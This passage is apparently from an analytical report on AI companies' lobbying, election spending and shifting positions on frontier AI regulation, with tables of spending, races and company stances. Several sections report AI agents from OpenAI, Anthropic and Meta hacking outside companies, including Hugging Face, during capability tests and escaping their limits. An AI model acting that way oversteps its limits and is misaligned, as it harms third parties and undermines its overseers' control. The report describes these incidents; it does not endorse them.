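| Nvidia | Chips | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Anthropic | Closed-API | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI | Closed-API | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The figures are approximate because analysts count filings differently. Issue One reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.62 million in 2025 and Microsoft spent $10.1 million.

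Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Nvidia spent $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

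These totals mostly reflect a company's size and the number of disputes it has with the government. Meta's lobbyists also work on privacy and children's online safety, and Nvidia's on chip export controls. Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to almost $1.6 million in the same quarter of 2026. That quarter, it was fighting the Pentagon over acceptable uses of its models, and its filing listed "acceptable use policy" among the subjects it had raised with legislators. Much of the increase may therefore have been unrelated to safety laws.

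Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. That total includes much more than lobbying on frontier safety, because companies also lobby about copyright, data centres and government purchases of AI.

The filings seldom reveal what a company wanted. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that listing a subject in a filing doesn't establish support or opposition. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI listed safety oversight, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, and antitrust protection for sharing information. It could have been asking for stricter assessments or trying to stop them. Depending on the wording, antitrust protection might help competitors warn each other about dangerous behaviour in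 their models or protect cooperation that harms customers.

Developers that spend more on lobbying do not necessarily oppose regulation more. Anthropic spent about $5.6 million in the first nine months of 2026 and OpenAI about $3.75 million, though Anthropic has usually taken the stricter position of the two. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* notes that some of these companies favour more oversight. Critics often treat lobbying money as money against regulation, and the same piece quotes the campaigner Brendan Steinhauser's complaint that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

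### Who paid for the election campaigns

Election spending is easier to interpret, because the groups that receive the money state their aims. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million in funds and pledges. It wants light regulation and federal preemption of state laws. It copied the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which had punished candidates who favoured strict rules and given money to friendly ones in both parties. It supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, from HR NEWS, reports that a linked nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming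 its donors, so public records show only part of the money.

Public First began months later to oppose it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million of his own money. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit, including a $20 million gift that Reuters reported in July 2026, on condition that the nonprofit not use the money for elections. That condition makes the gift weaker evidence of Anthropic's electoral aims, but if a company pays for a group's staff and issue campaigns, the group can spend more of its other donations on candidates.

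Meta set up its own super PACs, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, in August and September 2025, and reportedly put tens of millions of dollars into each. Meta intended them mainly for elections in the states, where legislators were writing most of the AI bills.

| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of Andreessen Horowitz | Investors' | Leading the Future | $25 million each |
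| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | An executive's | Leading the Future | $25 million together |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | The company's | Leading the Future's network | $100,000 |
| Meta | The company's | Its own super PACs | Tens of millions each |
| Dario Amodei | An executive's | Public First | $1 million |
| Anthropic | The company's | Nonprofit associated with Public First | Millions, none of it for elections |

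The Brockmans gave their own money, so headlines that call Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC" are misleading. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September 2026, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

The industry's pledges were much larger than its spending on federal candidates. By July it had committed at least $265 million through super PACs, according to Quartz. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs ended up spending $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, citing Molly White's tracker of technology money.

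### Targets and results

The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York in June 2026. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, about two-fifths of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on all primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not give Leading the Future a nominee who opposed regulation.

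After that race the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

The table lists the main races where it is clear how much was spent and which side the money supported. Its sources are Stan; Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*; and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which repeats figures from TechCrunch.

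| Candidate | Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (Democrat) | New York primary, House | $8.1 million against from Leading the Future; about $15 million for from Public First | Lost |
| Darline Graham (Republican) | South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for, from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (Republican) | Montana, House | $590,428 for from American Mission; over $1 million against from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger safeguards | Lost |
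| Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | North Carolina, House | Over $500,000 for from American Mission | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Florida, House | Over $300,000 for from Leading the Future, in the primaries | Won |
| Valerie Foushee (Democrat) | North Carolina, House | Over $1.6 million for from a Public First committee, in the primary | Won |
| Scott Wiener (Democrat) | California, House | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting him | Ahead in early November |

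These results are a poor measure of what voters think about AI laws. Democrats won both chambers, and most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, including candidates backed by Public First. Graham lost a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, so other problems hurt her more than her donors did. Data centres probably mattered in some races. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same night, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over them helped Democrats. But someone can vote against a data centre because of electricity bills without having a view on safety audits.

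Counts of victories can overstate how much spending affects elections. White's *Election results* reports that AI and cryptocurrency groups achieved the aim of their spending in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats. A committee can get a record like that by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, perhaps in the hope of gaining access to them.

### Whether the money follows business model or belief

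Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, funded opposition to strict AI rules, as did Meta and the president of OpenAI. Anthropic, which sells the same kind of product as OpenAI, funded groups that ask for strict rules. This spending only partly fits the theory that large developers want regulation in order to keep newcomers out. Under that theory, start-up investors would fund the opposition, as Andreessen Horowitz did, but Meta and OpenAI's president would fund the groups asking for strict rules, because their companies are among the most powerful in the industry.

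A defender of the capture hypothesis could object that Andreessen Horowitz doesn't represent only start-ups. Sledge describes Leading the Future's backers as OpenAI's president and investors, so the two largest sources of money may have had a shared interest in OpenAI. That would explain the alliance, but not why people with a stake in a leading closed-API developer opposed strict rules, if such rules would have protected it from competition.

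A wish for lighter regulation explains that side more easily. As in the dispute over preemption, only Anthropic's conduct is hard to explain this way.

How much Anthropic gave up is uncertain. Twenty million dollars is a large political gift but only 2 per cent of the cost of a billion-dollar training run. The political risk may have been greater than the expense. The Trump administration was trying to block state AI laws, and a month before the reported gift it had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models. Funding a group that wants stronger safeguards was unlikely to improve relations with the administration. The gift is therefore moderately good evidence that Anthropic's leaders meant what they said, even allowing for its appeal to cautious customers.

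The answer also depends on whether gifts by individuals count. Among company donors, a closed-API developer funded the side that wants strict rules, and Meta, which was an open-weight developer when it created its super PACs, funded the other side. This pattern fits the simple business-model account, but it rests on just two developers and no longer holds if Brockman is included.

There is a good case for including Brockman, because the belief explanation concerns what a company's leaders think, and a personal gift of $25 million is strong evidence of what a leader wants. But Miller and colleagues report that the Brockmans gave $50 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republican campaigns, so the gift could reflect party loyalty or a wish to stay on good terms with the administration rather than his view of AI risk.

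OpenAI welcomed the weakened RAISE Act in December 2025, but six months later a network that OpenAI's president had helped to fund spent $8.1 million to keep one of the law's authors out of Congress.

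## Companies that changed their business or their position

OpenAI and Anthropic differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of a business model. Comparing a company with its own past removes some of those differences, because its founders, culture and history stay more or less the same. If the company starts to earn money in a new way and then changes its position on regulation, the new business is a plausible cause.

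This design can mislead when another event changes every company's position at the same time. Suppose a developer closes its models and, over the next year, moves from 2 to 4 on the five-step scale of support for bills. If developers that kept the same business moved up by 1.5 points on average, the change of business explains only half a point. Economists call this subtraction difference-in-differences, and it works only if the outside event would have affected both groups equally.

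The rules also have to be comparable to show that a company changed its position. A company that opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and backed the Illinois audit law in 2026 may not have changed its mind, because the Illinois law requires much less. A company can also change its business before its position without the first change causing the second, since leaders who become more worried about AI may change both.

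### The Hugging Face incident

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

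Incidents at other developers soon became public too. Anthropic announced in July that its models had hacked three companies during tests, and it disclosed a fourth case on 9 September, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Fortune (2026) reports that a Meta model had also hacked a company.

A company that asked for stricter rules that autumn might therefore have done so regardless of its business model. But the shock didn't affect all developers equally. OpenAI had caused the best-known incident, and Florida later sought an order barring the company from developing new models without independent safeguards (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Subtracting the other companies' change in position from OpenAI's would not remove the effect of having caused that incident.

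Positions from before 11 July are more useful for this reason, since the incident can't have caused them.

### Meta's closed model

Meta is the best test, because its business changed while Mark Zuckerberg stayed in charge. If commercial interests explain developers' positions, Meta should have opposed limits on open weights while it was giving away its Llama models. After it closed its leading model, it should have cared less about such limits, or even welcomed them as a burden on developers that still published weights.

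| Date | Meta's models | Meta's position |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama, with open weights | Zuckerberg calls open source necessary for a good future with AI |
| July 2025 | Llama, with open weights | He says Meta must be careful about what it opens; Meta refuses the European code |
| February 2026 | Llama, with open weights | Meta puts $65 million into state elections |
| April 2026 | Releases Muse Spark as a closed model | It hopes to open later versions |
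| June 2026 | Leading model closed | It has not agreed to voluntary federal reviews |
| July 2026 | Leading model closed | It signs the open-weight letter |
| August 2026 | Opens Muse Glimmer, a smaller model | Zuckerberg rejects review before release |
| September 2026 | Releases Muse Spark 1.3 without saying whether it will open the weights | Meta signs the White House accord |
| October 2026 | Opens Muse Spark Open; keeps the stronger Muse Wonder closed | – |

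The four months from 8 April to 10 August matter most, because Meta had closed its leading model and had not yet resumed publishing weights. Its positions on regulation did not move in the predicted direction during that time.

An executive order of 2 June invited developers to show their most capable models to the federal government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government on such tests, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to them in May. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Meta was the only major American developer that hadn't agreed. If keeping a model closed makes a developer more willing to accept review, Meta should have joined its competitors that spring.

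Quartz (2026) reports that in late July Zuckerberg also argued against barring Chinese open-weight models from the American market. Such a ban would have removed some of the cheapest alternatives to the model Meta had just closed.

A defender of the commercial explanation can reply that Meta always meant the closure to be temporary. On the day it released Muse Spark, Meta said it hoped to publish later versions under an open-source licence (The Next Web, 2026). A company that expects to give away models again within months has good reason to keep defending open weights. Meta also earned most of its money from advertising throughout, so its main business never changed. Both replies are reasonable, but anyone who makes them gives up the claim that how a developer distributes its models predicts its positions.

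Zuckerberg's stated beliefs changed less than his release policy. In 2024 he argued that open source would keep power from concentrating in a few companies (Fortune, 2025), and he made much the same argument in his August 2026 essay. The exception was his July 2025 warning about what Meta should open.

Quartz (2026) reports that Muse Spark took nine months to build, so work began around the time of that warning. Zuckerberg may have closed the model because he had become more worried, or he may have voiced the worry because he was already planning a closed model. Either way, he didn't go on to support a law restricting open weights. He wrote in August that restricting the open-source ecosystem would be a mistake, according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*.

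Meta's acceptance of outside auditors in the White House accord is the clearest change in its record, although the accord is only voluntary. Pielemeier and colleagues found no reference to external audits in Meta's August essay, yet seven weeks later the company signed an accord that included them. Meta's move to closed models can't easily explain the change, because by then it was releasing open models again. The summer's incidents and pressure from the White House are more likely causes.

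Meta now keeps its best model closed while offering another with open weights, which will allow a better test of whether commercial interest explains its position on regulation. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company cited security and performance in explaining its approach to the two models. If Meta continues to keep its best model closed, a law that restricted open weights only for the most capable models would do little harm to its business. If it fought such a law anyway, commercial interest would be a poor explanation. The European Union's AI Act already makes a similar distinction, since its exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

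### OpenAI's changes of position

OpenAI is the reverse case. It has sold access to closed models since before 2023, but its positions have changed several times.

| Date | Business and events | Position on regulation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Sells access to closed models | Sam Altman asks for an agency to license the most capable models |
| March 2025 | Same business; new administration since January | Asks for federal preemption of state laws |
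| August 2025 | Publishes the weights of gpt-oss | Asks California to accept other commitments in place of SB 53 |
| October 2025 | Completes its corporate restructuring | – |
| April and May 2026 | – | Supports a liability shield in Illinois, then the state's audit law |
| June 2026 | – | Asks for mandatory federal tests, with no power to block |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face incident | Signs the open-weight letter |
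| September 2026 | Releases GPT-6 Astra; is preparing to sell shares to the public | Calls for mandatory national rules and backs four Californian bills |

No new source of income can explain why the leading AI companies changed their position between 2023 and 2025. In March, Axios (2025) reported that they had gone from "begging for regulation" to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China. OpenAI's request for preemption of state laws, the subject of Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, fitted the new message. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing system in 2023, but at a Senate hearing in May 2025 he agreed that requiring prior approval for AI models would be disastrous.

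Several companies changed their message within months of a change of president, which suggests politics was the cause. OpenAI had also grown a great deal since 2023 and had more to lose from delay, but gradual growth would not explain why several companies changed at about the same time.

OpenAI opposed some rules on open-source projects two years before it released gpt-oss, though the release might have given it a new reason to protect open weights. In May 2023, it wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that open-source projects below a significant level of capability should not need licences or audits. Lehane (2026) made a similar point in OpenAI's September 2026 call for national rules, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

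OpenAI's restructuring is even harder to connect with a change of position. In October 2025 the company finished turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated mission as well as profit. If the change mainly gave investors more power, OpenAI might have become more hostile to regulation. In April 2026 it supported a bill that would limit liability for catastrophic harm, as Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports, but soon afterwards it supported mandatory audits.

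### Whether the incident changed OpenAI's position

NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* calls OpenAI's 9 September announcement a reversal and links it to the Hugging Face break-in. The dates only partly fit this account, because OpenAI had already asked Congress for mandatory tests in its blueprint in early June, more than five weeks before the break-in.

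OpenAI had also turned towards state laws before it traced the attack to its agents. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* described a plan to set national policy state by state, because the industry's push for a friendly federal law was failing. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, was "pleasantly surprised" that the company had endorsed the Illinois audits. Chris Lehane defended the same strategy in print on 15 July, five days before OpenAI made the link to its agents.

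In September OpenAI added four things:

- a deadline, since it wanted Congress to act before adjourning in December;
- support for four Californian bills, on safety assessors, auditors, children's use of chatbots and the screening of gene synthesis orders;
- a duty to notify an organisation promptly if a model gets past its security and reaches protected systems or data;
- shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

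The incident probably explains the duty to notify, which closely matches what happened at Hugging Face. The California endorsements are weaker evidence of a change of mind, because they came too late to do much to help the bills pass. All four bills had already passed the legislature, and Governor Newsom signed the two on assessors and auditors the day OpenAI announced its support, The Business Times reports.

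NDTV adds that OpenAI had lobbied against some of the four. Lehane attributes the change to a "recent jump in capabilities" and does not mention Hugging Face by name. His explanation is plausible, because OpenAI had released Astra a week earlier. But if the Hugging Face incident embarrassed OpenAI, the company would also have preferred to talk about capabilities.

OpenAI tends to support laws late. Lehane lists SB 53 among the laws that the company "has supported", but in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed it, OpenAI was asking for a way to comply without following it. The company welcomed New York's RAISE Act after the state agreed to soften it. If OpenAI usually endorses a law once opposing it is pointless, its endorsements are poor evidence of what its leaders believe.

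It is better to compare OpenAI's positions on whether the government should be able to stop a release, a question that came up throughout the period. The licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023 would have had that power. He rejected prior approval in 2025, and the blueprint of June 2026 ruled out a veto. The September statement calls for governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but not for an agency that could refuse a release. OpenAI was therefore still asking for less government power over releases in September 2026 than in 2023, so calling the change a "reversal" is an overstatement.

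According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, which is better evidence that its leaders had become more worried. A company that pauses loses time while competitors keep working, so OpenAI would not have done it merely for good publicity. Still, it was facing Florida's court case and angry legislators, and continuing to train models that kept escaping their limits would have exposed it to more claims.

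OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, but their positions moved in opposite directions, so the planned offerings alone don't explain the changes. OpenAI's tone became stricter, possibly because investors like predictable rules and dislike rogue agents, while Anthropic's October draft bill was weaker than its June plan.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's requests for regulation became stricter. In 2025 it mainly asked for disclosure, as when it supported SB 53. In June 2026 it asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

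Between these requests, Anthropic loosened one of its own commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, had committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

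A company worried about AI's dangers could have made both changes, even though they can look hypocritical. If one of two equally advanced labs pauses alone, the other overtakes it and may build the dangerous model anyway, so the pause hurts the first lab and achieves little. A law that stops both labs avoids this problem. A company that reasons this way would give up its own promise and ask for a law. Anthropic asked for one four months after giving up its promise.

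Anthropic may also have acted for commercial reasons, since it removed a limit that applied only to itself and then asked for one that would apply to its competitors as well.

The strictness of the law Anthropic wants helps to separate these readings. If the company wants a law to replace its promise, it should ask for one about as strict as the promise was. The June framework was roughly that strict, since an agency could have acted on an inadequate evaluation. The October draft was less strict than the promise, because a judge could block a model only if the danger were imminent. Anthropic may have retreated because the administration suspended its models in June, but it may also have wanted to avoid interruptions, as a company about to go public ordinarily would.

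Anthropic asked for blocking powers in June and first disclosed its own incidents in July, so the incidents can't explain the request. A new model may have had more influence. Lau and Frame (2026), in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Anthropic briefed senior officials in April and that the briefing increased the administration's national security concerns. If the company's leaders believed their own briefing, they had reason to want more than disclosure.

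Anthropic's share offering could provide another before-and-after comparison. In its public filing of 26 October, the company warned investors that some proposed laws could nationalise frontier AI systems or force their shutdown. Its seven co-founders will still control 50.1 per cent of shareholder votes, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Anthropic opposes strict laws after the sale, it won't be because outside shareholders outvoted the founders, though the founders might have been responding to a falling share price.

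### xAI's record

Elon Musk supported SB 1047 in 2024, but xAI's later record on strict regulation is mixed. It accepted the safety chapter of the European code but not the chapters on transparency and copyright, and in December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, a law that makes developers publish information about their training data. Lau and Frame report that in May 2026 xAI agreed to give the federal testing centre early access to its models. Its parent company, SpaceX, signed the open-weight letter.

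xAI's positions are fairly consistent if it distinguishes rules about dangerous models from rules about its training data. It has accepted tests and safety duties, perhaps because of Musk's long-standing fears about AI, but resisted disclosing how it trains models, perhaps to protect trade secrets. The federal tests were voluntary, though, whereas SB 1047 would have bound xAI by law, so accepting the tests doesn't show that Musk would still support a similar bill.

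His business changed as well. In May, SpaceX was among eight companies that agreed to supply AI to classified military networks. The agreement gave it another reason to stay on good terms with the administration, so its cooperation with federal testing is even weaker evidence of sincere support.

### Which explanations fit the dates

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI acted very much like a company that wanted to shape inevitable rules. By July, three states had passed laws that together amounted to a national framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The Illinois House had passed its bill unanimously. OpenAI promoted the Illinois law in other states, which looks like what Meckling called hedging.

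Public opinion was another reason to bargain. In May Lehane told Axios (2026) that bad politics could crush AI companies unless they found ways to share the wealth they create. He was already worried about voters before the public heard of rogue agents at Hugging Face.

Worry about its models may still have contributed to OpenAI's change of position, alongside a wish to influence laws it could no longer prevent. The June plan, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, reported "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that help to build better ones.

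Malone News interprets the same events more harshly, comparing OpenAI and Anthropic to the Chicago meatpackers of 1906, who accepted federal inspection that smaller producers could less easily afford. It argues that the companies had their proposals ready and used the alarm in September to advance them. OpenAI's blueprint was already three months old by then, which supports the claim about readiness. But the claim about small competitors doesn't fit OpenAI's proposal, which would have covered only a handful of well-resourced laboratories.

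The political climate could explain both of OpenAI's main changes, but only if different parts of it mattered each time. The request for preemption in 2025 matched the new administration's wishes, but the call for mandatory rules in 2026 did not. Lau and colleagues report that in the same month as that call, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. OpenAI may instead have been responding to voters or preparing for a Democratic Congress. Lau and colleagues also report that in an exit poll that November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates.

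OpenAI's change between 2023 and 2025 is the only one that fits a single explanation well, namely a shift in the political climate. It followed an election, other companies changed at the same time, and no new business model or major incident came first. Anthropic's request for blocking powers in June 2026 best fits a change of belief, because such powers were not about to become law and the administration preferred voluntary reviews. Anthropic may also have wanted to slow competitors, but it would have had that motive in 2025 too, when it was asking only for disclosure.

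OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 is consistent with almost every explanation for a change of position, because it came after an incident, a more capable model, a wave of state laws and a fall in the industry's popularity, while the company was preparing to sell shares.

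## Risk beliefs and safety identity as predictors

A company may have a commercial motive that nobody has noticed, so the lack of a known one does not show that its leaders' beliefs explain its conduct. Beliefs and safety identity therefore need their own measures, which can then be compared with companies' positions.

### Measuring belief separately from policy

What a leader said before he had a product to protect is the best evidence of his beliefs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he began working on AI's risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed, and links to a research paper he co-wrote that year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Amodei now puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent.

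Other leaders spoke about AI risk just as early. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Elon Musk compared AI research to summoning a demon in 2014, nine years before he started xAI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, called talk of doomsday "pretty irresponsible" in 2017.

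AI leaders' early worry about the technology's risks is a poor predictor of their companies' positions on bills. Altman and Amodei were similarly worried early on, yet OpenAI has resisted most of the rules on which it and Anthropic disagreed.

A company's governance shows how far its founders limited their own power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares, describes a public benefit corporation whose purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. Founders who cared only about profit would have had little reason to give outsiders that power. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than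 an AI safety body.

OpenAI began as a non-profit and is now a public benefit corporation too, so legal form can't explain why the two companies disagree.

Safety ratings measure current practice. The most detailed is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

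Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01 on a scale where 4 is an A, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta came fourth. Chinese developers Alibaba and Z.ai took the next two places, ahead of xAI with 0.65, DeepSeek with 0.47 and Mistral in last place (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

The index is not entirely independent of the companies' policy positions. Its reviewers advised both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their public policy with their safety commitments, so the companies' lobbying may have lowered their grades. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the group whose lawyer criticised Anthropic's draft bill. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores to remove that influence.

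### How well the measures predict positions

| Company | Leader's view of catastrophe | Place in the safety index | Position on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Worried by 2016 | 1st | Would let the government block a dangerous model |
| OpenAI | Worried by 2015 | 2nd | Wants mandatory federal tests without a power to block |
| Google | Worried by 2023 | 3rd | Wants developers to certify their own models to an industry-funded body |
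| Meta | Dismissive in 2017 | 4th | Rejects review before release |
| xAI | Worried by 2014 | 7th | Musk backed SB 1047; xAI signed only the safety chapter of the European code |
| Mistral | Plays down the danger, according to the index's reviewers | 9th | Lobbied for lighter European rules, then signed the code |
| Cohere | Thinks other harms deserve more attention | Not rated | Objects to the leading labs writing the rules |

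The top four companies rank in the same order on safety practice and on how much power they would give an outside body before a release. Four companies can be ranked in 24 ways, so the two orders would match by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

The safety ranking is only limited evidence that safety identity predicts a developer's stance on regulation. Business model predicts roughly the same order for OpenAI, Google and Meta, since Meta has the longest history of publishing model weights. The safety ranking adds only the prediction that Anthropic will favor stricter regulation than OpenAI, and a random guess about that pair would have an even chance of being right.

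Safety records also fail to predict the positions of xAI and Mistral. xAI has one of the worst records in the index, and the index's reviewers found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team, yet Musk endorsed a strict bill that would have covered the company. His stated beliefs do predict that endorsement. Mistral signed the European code, although neither its leaders' views nor its low score would have predicted it.

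### What Anthropic and OpenAI gave up

Ratings can reward companies for publishing the right documents. Costly signals are better evidence, provided the company could have avoided the cost.

Anthropic's clearest loss is government business. It refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has warned investors that other customers may delay purchases because of the dispute.

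Anthropic's competitors were in a position to benefit from its rejection of the arrangement. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that OpenAI and Google were negotiating to take it up, although many of their own employees objected.

Commercial motives could still explain Anthropic's refusal. It may have impressed private customers and recruits, and Anthropic may have expected the government to back down. The refusal is also better evidence of safety identity than of belief in catastrophe, because someone can oppose mass surveillance without thinking that AI might escape human control.

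In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January 2027. It wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its behaviour. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and would extend the delay if its safeguards were not ready.

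Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10 per cent (an invented figure), selling it six weeks later would cost roughly $775 million in sales. That is a large sum, but small compared with the $131 billion he says the company had on hand.

The delay also had commercial benefits. Protecting the weights from theft protects Anthropic's most valuable property, and better behaviour makes a model a better product. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that month, so it still had new models to sell. Its newly listed shares rose 5 per cent on the day of the announcement, but investors may have been reacting to something else, since Amodei also wrote that Claude was helping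 Anthropic replace software it used to buy.

Anthropic also held back an earlier Mythos model, sharing it with partners to find and fix security flaws instead of releasing it widely (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*). The company gave up general sales of the model, but a restricted release also makes a model harder for competitors to copy, and suggesting that it is too powerful for the public is good advertising.

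OpenAI's pauses are harder to interpret. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), slowed other development and temporarily stopped work on its next-generation Astra model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The pauses delayed its work, but they also reduced the risk of another break-in and the lawsuits that might follow. The staged release of GPT-2 is just as ambiguous, though no such incident preceded it.

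However, the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice. The signals support a similarly moderate conclusion, that Anthropic's leaders will give up real money for their principles but nobody has seen them risk the company's survival.

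### The employees' letter

Employees don't set company policy, so their beliefs are worth checking separately. In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They feared that AI systems might speed up their own development until people could no longer understand or control the results.

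The signatories wanted governments to have the option to slow AI later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, both signed the letter. On the same day, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". If people simply adopted beliefs that suited their employer's business model, few senior people outside Anthropic and OpenAI should have signed. Zhao's signature shows that someone can worry about AI while working for a company that opposes strict rules. It also suggests that a company's position depends on the beliefs of whoever controls it, in Meta's case Zuckerberg.

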